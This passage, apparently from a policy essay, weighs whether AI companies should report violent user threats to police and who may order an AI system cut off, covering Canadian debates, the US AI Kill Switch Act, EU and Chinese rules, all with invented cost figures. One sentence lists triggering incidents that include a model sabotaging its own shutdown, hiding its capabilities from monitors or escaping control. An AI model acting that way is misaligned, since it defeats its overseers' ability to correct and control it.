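Critics of a reporting duty expect it to make companies report far too much. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, argues that a company facing penalties for silence would pass on every ambiguous conversation, leaving the police to sort true threats from fiction and venting. The cybersecurity law expert Emily Laidlaw told The Canadian Press, in *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". She does not oppose a duty altogether, and told paNOW that a law would have to be narrow enough to protect users' privacy while requiring companies to tell the police about deeply concerning threats.

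Wider reporting could do more harm than good if it overloads the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts a year look worrying, that 10 of their owners will attack someone, and that a company now refers 800 of the accounts to the police, including 5 of the attackers'. If the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, they prevent 2.5 a year. If the company had to refer all 10,000 accounts, the police would hear about all 10 attackers. But if the extra work halved their success rate to 25%, they would still prevent only 2.5 attacks, and 9,200 more people would have been reported. At the earlier guesses of $5,000 per referral and $100 million per attack, the wider duty is worthwhile only if the police still prevent at least about 30% of the attacks reported to them.

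That calculation leaves out the many people who, as Diab points out, use chatbots to work through difficult emotions and may stop if they think anything they write could lead to a police report. Some would move to open-weight models, where nobody reads what they write. Supporters of referral can reply that OpenAI already reports users, and that its 200 or so referrals in a quarter amount to fewer than one user in a million. Users would find that rate more reassuring if every company published its figures.

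Diab's other objection is that companies see only fragments of language. But a referral only requires the company to pass on information that the police can combine with their own, not to predict a crime. The police in Tumbler Ridge, for example, knew that the shooter had been in hospital involuntarily more than once, and they had seized guns from her home and returned them at the lawful owner's request.

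*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) proposes starting with a requirement that companies publish their standards for reporting to the police and yearly totals of those reports. Geist fears that a lower threshold for reporting would spread from chatbots to email and everything else people write online. Bill C-34 adopts much of his proposal. Publication alone would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, but it might have led outsiders to question the company's imminence requirement before the shooting.

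The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects to the commission itself. According to CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026), its representatives told MPs that the bill leaves an enormous range of questions to future regulations, and that companies afraid of fines could suppress lawful speech. Part of the government's reply is in the bill, which requires the commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes guidelines. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

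Some people propose an office between the companies and the police to screen reports. Van Dort suggests a tipline whose experts would decide which reports to forward. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to an agency that decides which ones to forward. Such an office could also notice when a user banned by one company turned up at another. Diab objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations to find what to report. The office could also receive more reports than it could handle, as the CyberTipline has, so it would need a limit on what companies send and enough staff to read the reports.

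### Powers to order a cut-off

Telling an official about a danger matters more if the official can act on it. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off all its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring graduated measures for a "credible risk", from slowing a model down to moving customers to an earlier version. The bill's term for these measures is "deployment corrections", which O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

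The department's power to give orders is narrower, because it could use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its capabilities from its monitors, escaping control, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A warning that people plan to misuse a model does not qualify, so the department could not issue an order in response to the Friday email.

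A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. This process is better than the one for the export-control order of June 2026, which had no such timetable. But the department would have to explain its decision only to Congress, not to the company, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

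The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. A company that defied one for a weekend might therefore pay $40 million, less than the $50 million that a weekend's cut-off costs in the earlier invented example. But the government could also sue, and the publicity would hurt, so few companies would choose to defy the order and pay the fine.

The bill was still pending on 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current congressional term ends in early January. The European Union gained powers that August to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers.

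China treats AI emergencies as part of its general system for managing disasters. Its February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. September 2025 guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. They recommend that companies monitor user inputs and model outputs in real time.

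China's rules thus treat early warning as a separate phase, whereas the American and European rules begin with an incident. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparedness underdeveloped, and most of its existing rules concern harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes. They recommend that China require developers to set danger thresholds and decide in advance what to do when a model crosses one. That would help with a model that has become too capable, but less with a tip that a particular group is planning misuse.

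### Company, police or government

The company should decide whether to suspend accounts, because it can see them and act within minutes. Its own interests also favor the right decision. Suppose an attack on hospitals would do $10 billion in damage, and the company expects lawsuits and lost trust to cost it only 1% of that. Even if its managers counted only the company's money, they would suspend the accounts if the tip was at least 0.04% likely to be true. The Friday email is well above that threshold, at 0.9%.

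The same managers would need to be 100% certain to justify a model-wide cut-off, because the company would pay the whole $50 million while other people would suffer nearly all the harm. If the managers counted everyone's losses, the threshold would be 1%. Lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge narrow this gap by making companies pay for more of the harm, but they come years too late to help the hospitals. The gap is the best argument for letting somebody outside the company order a wide restriction.

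The police are poorly placed to order access cut. They can visit a suspect and find out whether the suspect has weapons or a record, but they seldom know what a model can do or who else depends on it. Their concern may also not be independent evidence, since whoever sent the anonymous warning may have written to them too.

A government office could compare the tip with secret intelligence and reports from other developers. But its officials may be too inclined to order a cut-off, because they would pay none of the $50 million and would be blamed for an attack. Officials may also say they cannot reveal their reasons, but they could share them in confidence with a few people at the company who have security clearance, and with a judge if the company objected.

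CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports of jailbreaks, share them across government and meet developers every month. The office running that process could also take in tips about planned attacks. Congress could let it order a company to cut off all access to a model before any harm occurred, but only for 24 hours, and only if an independent source supported the warning and narrower measures had failed or could not work. A judge would have to approve any extension. On the Friday in the example, the company would suspend the accounts itself and call the office. An official who wanted the whole model kept off past Saturday night would have to find a judge on a weekend, as the police already do for urgent search warrants.
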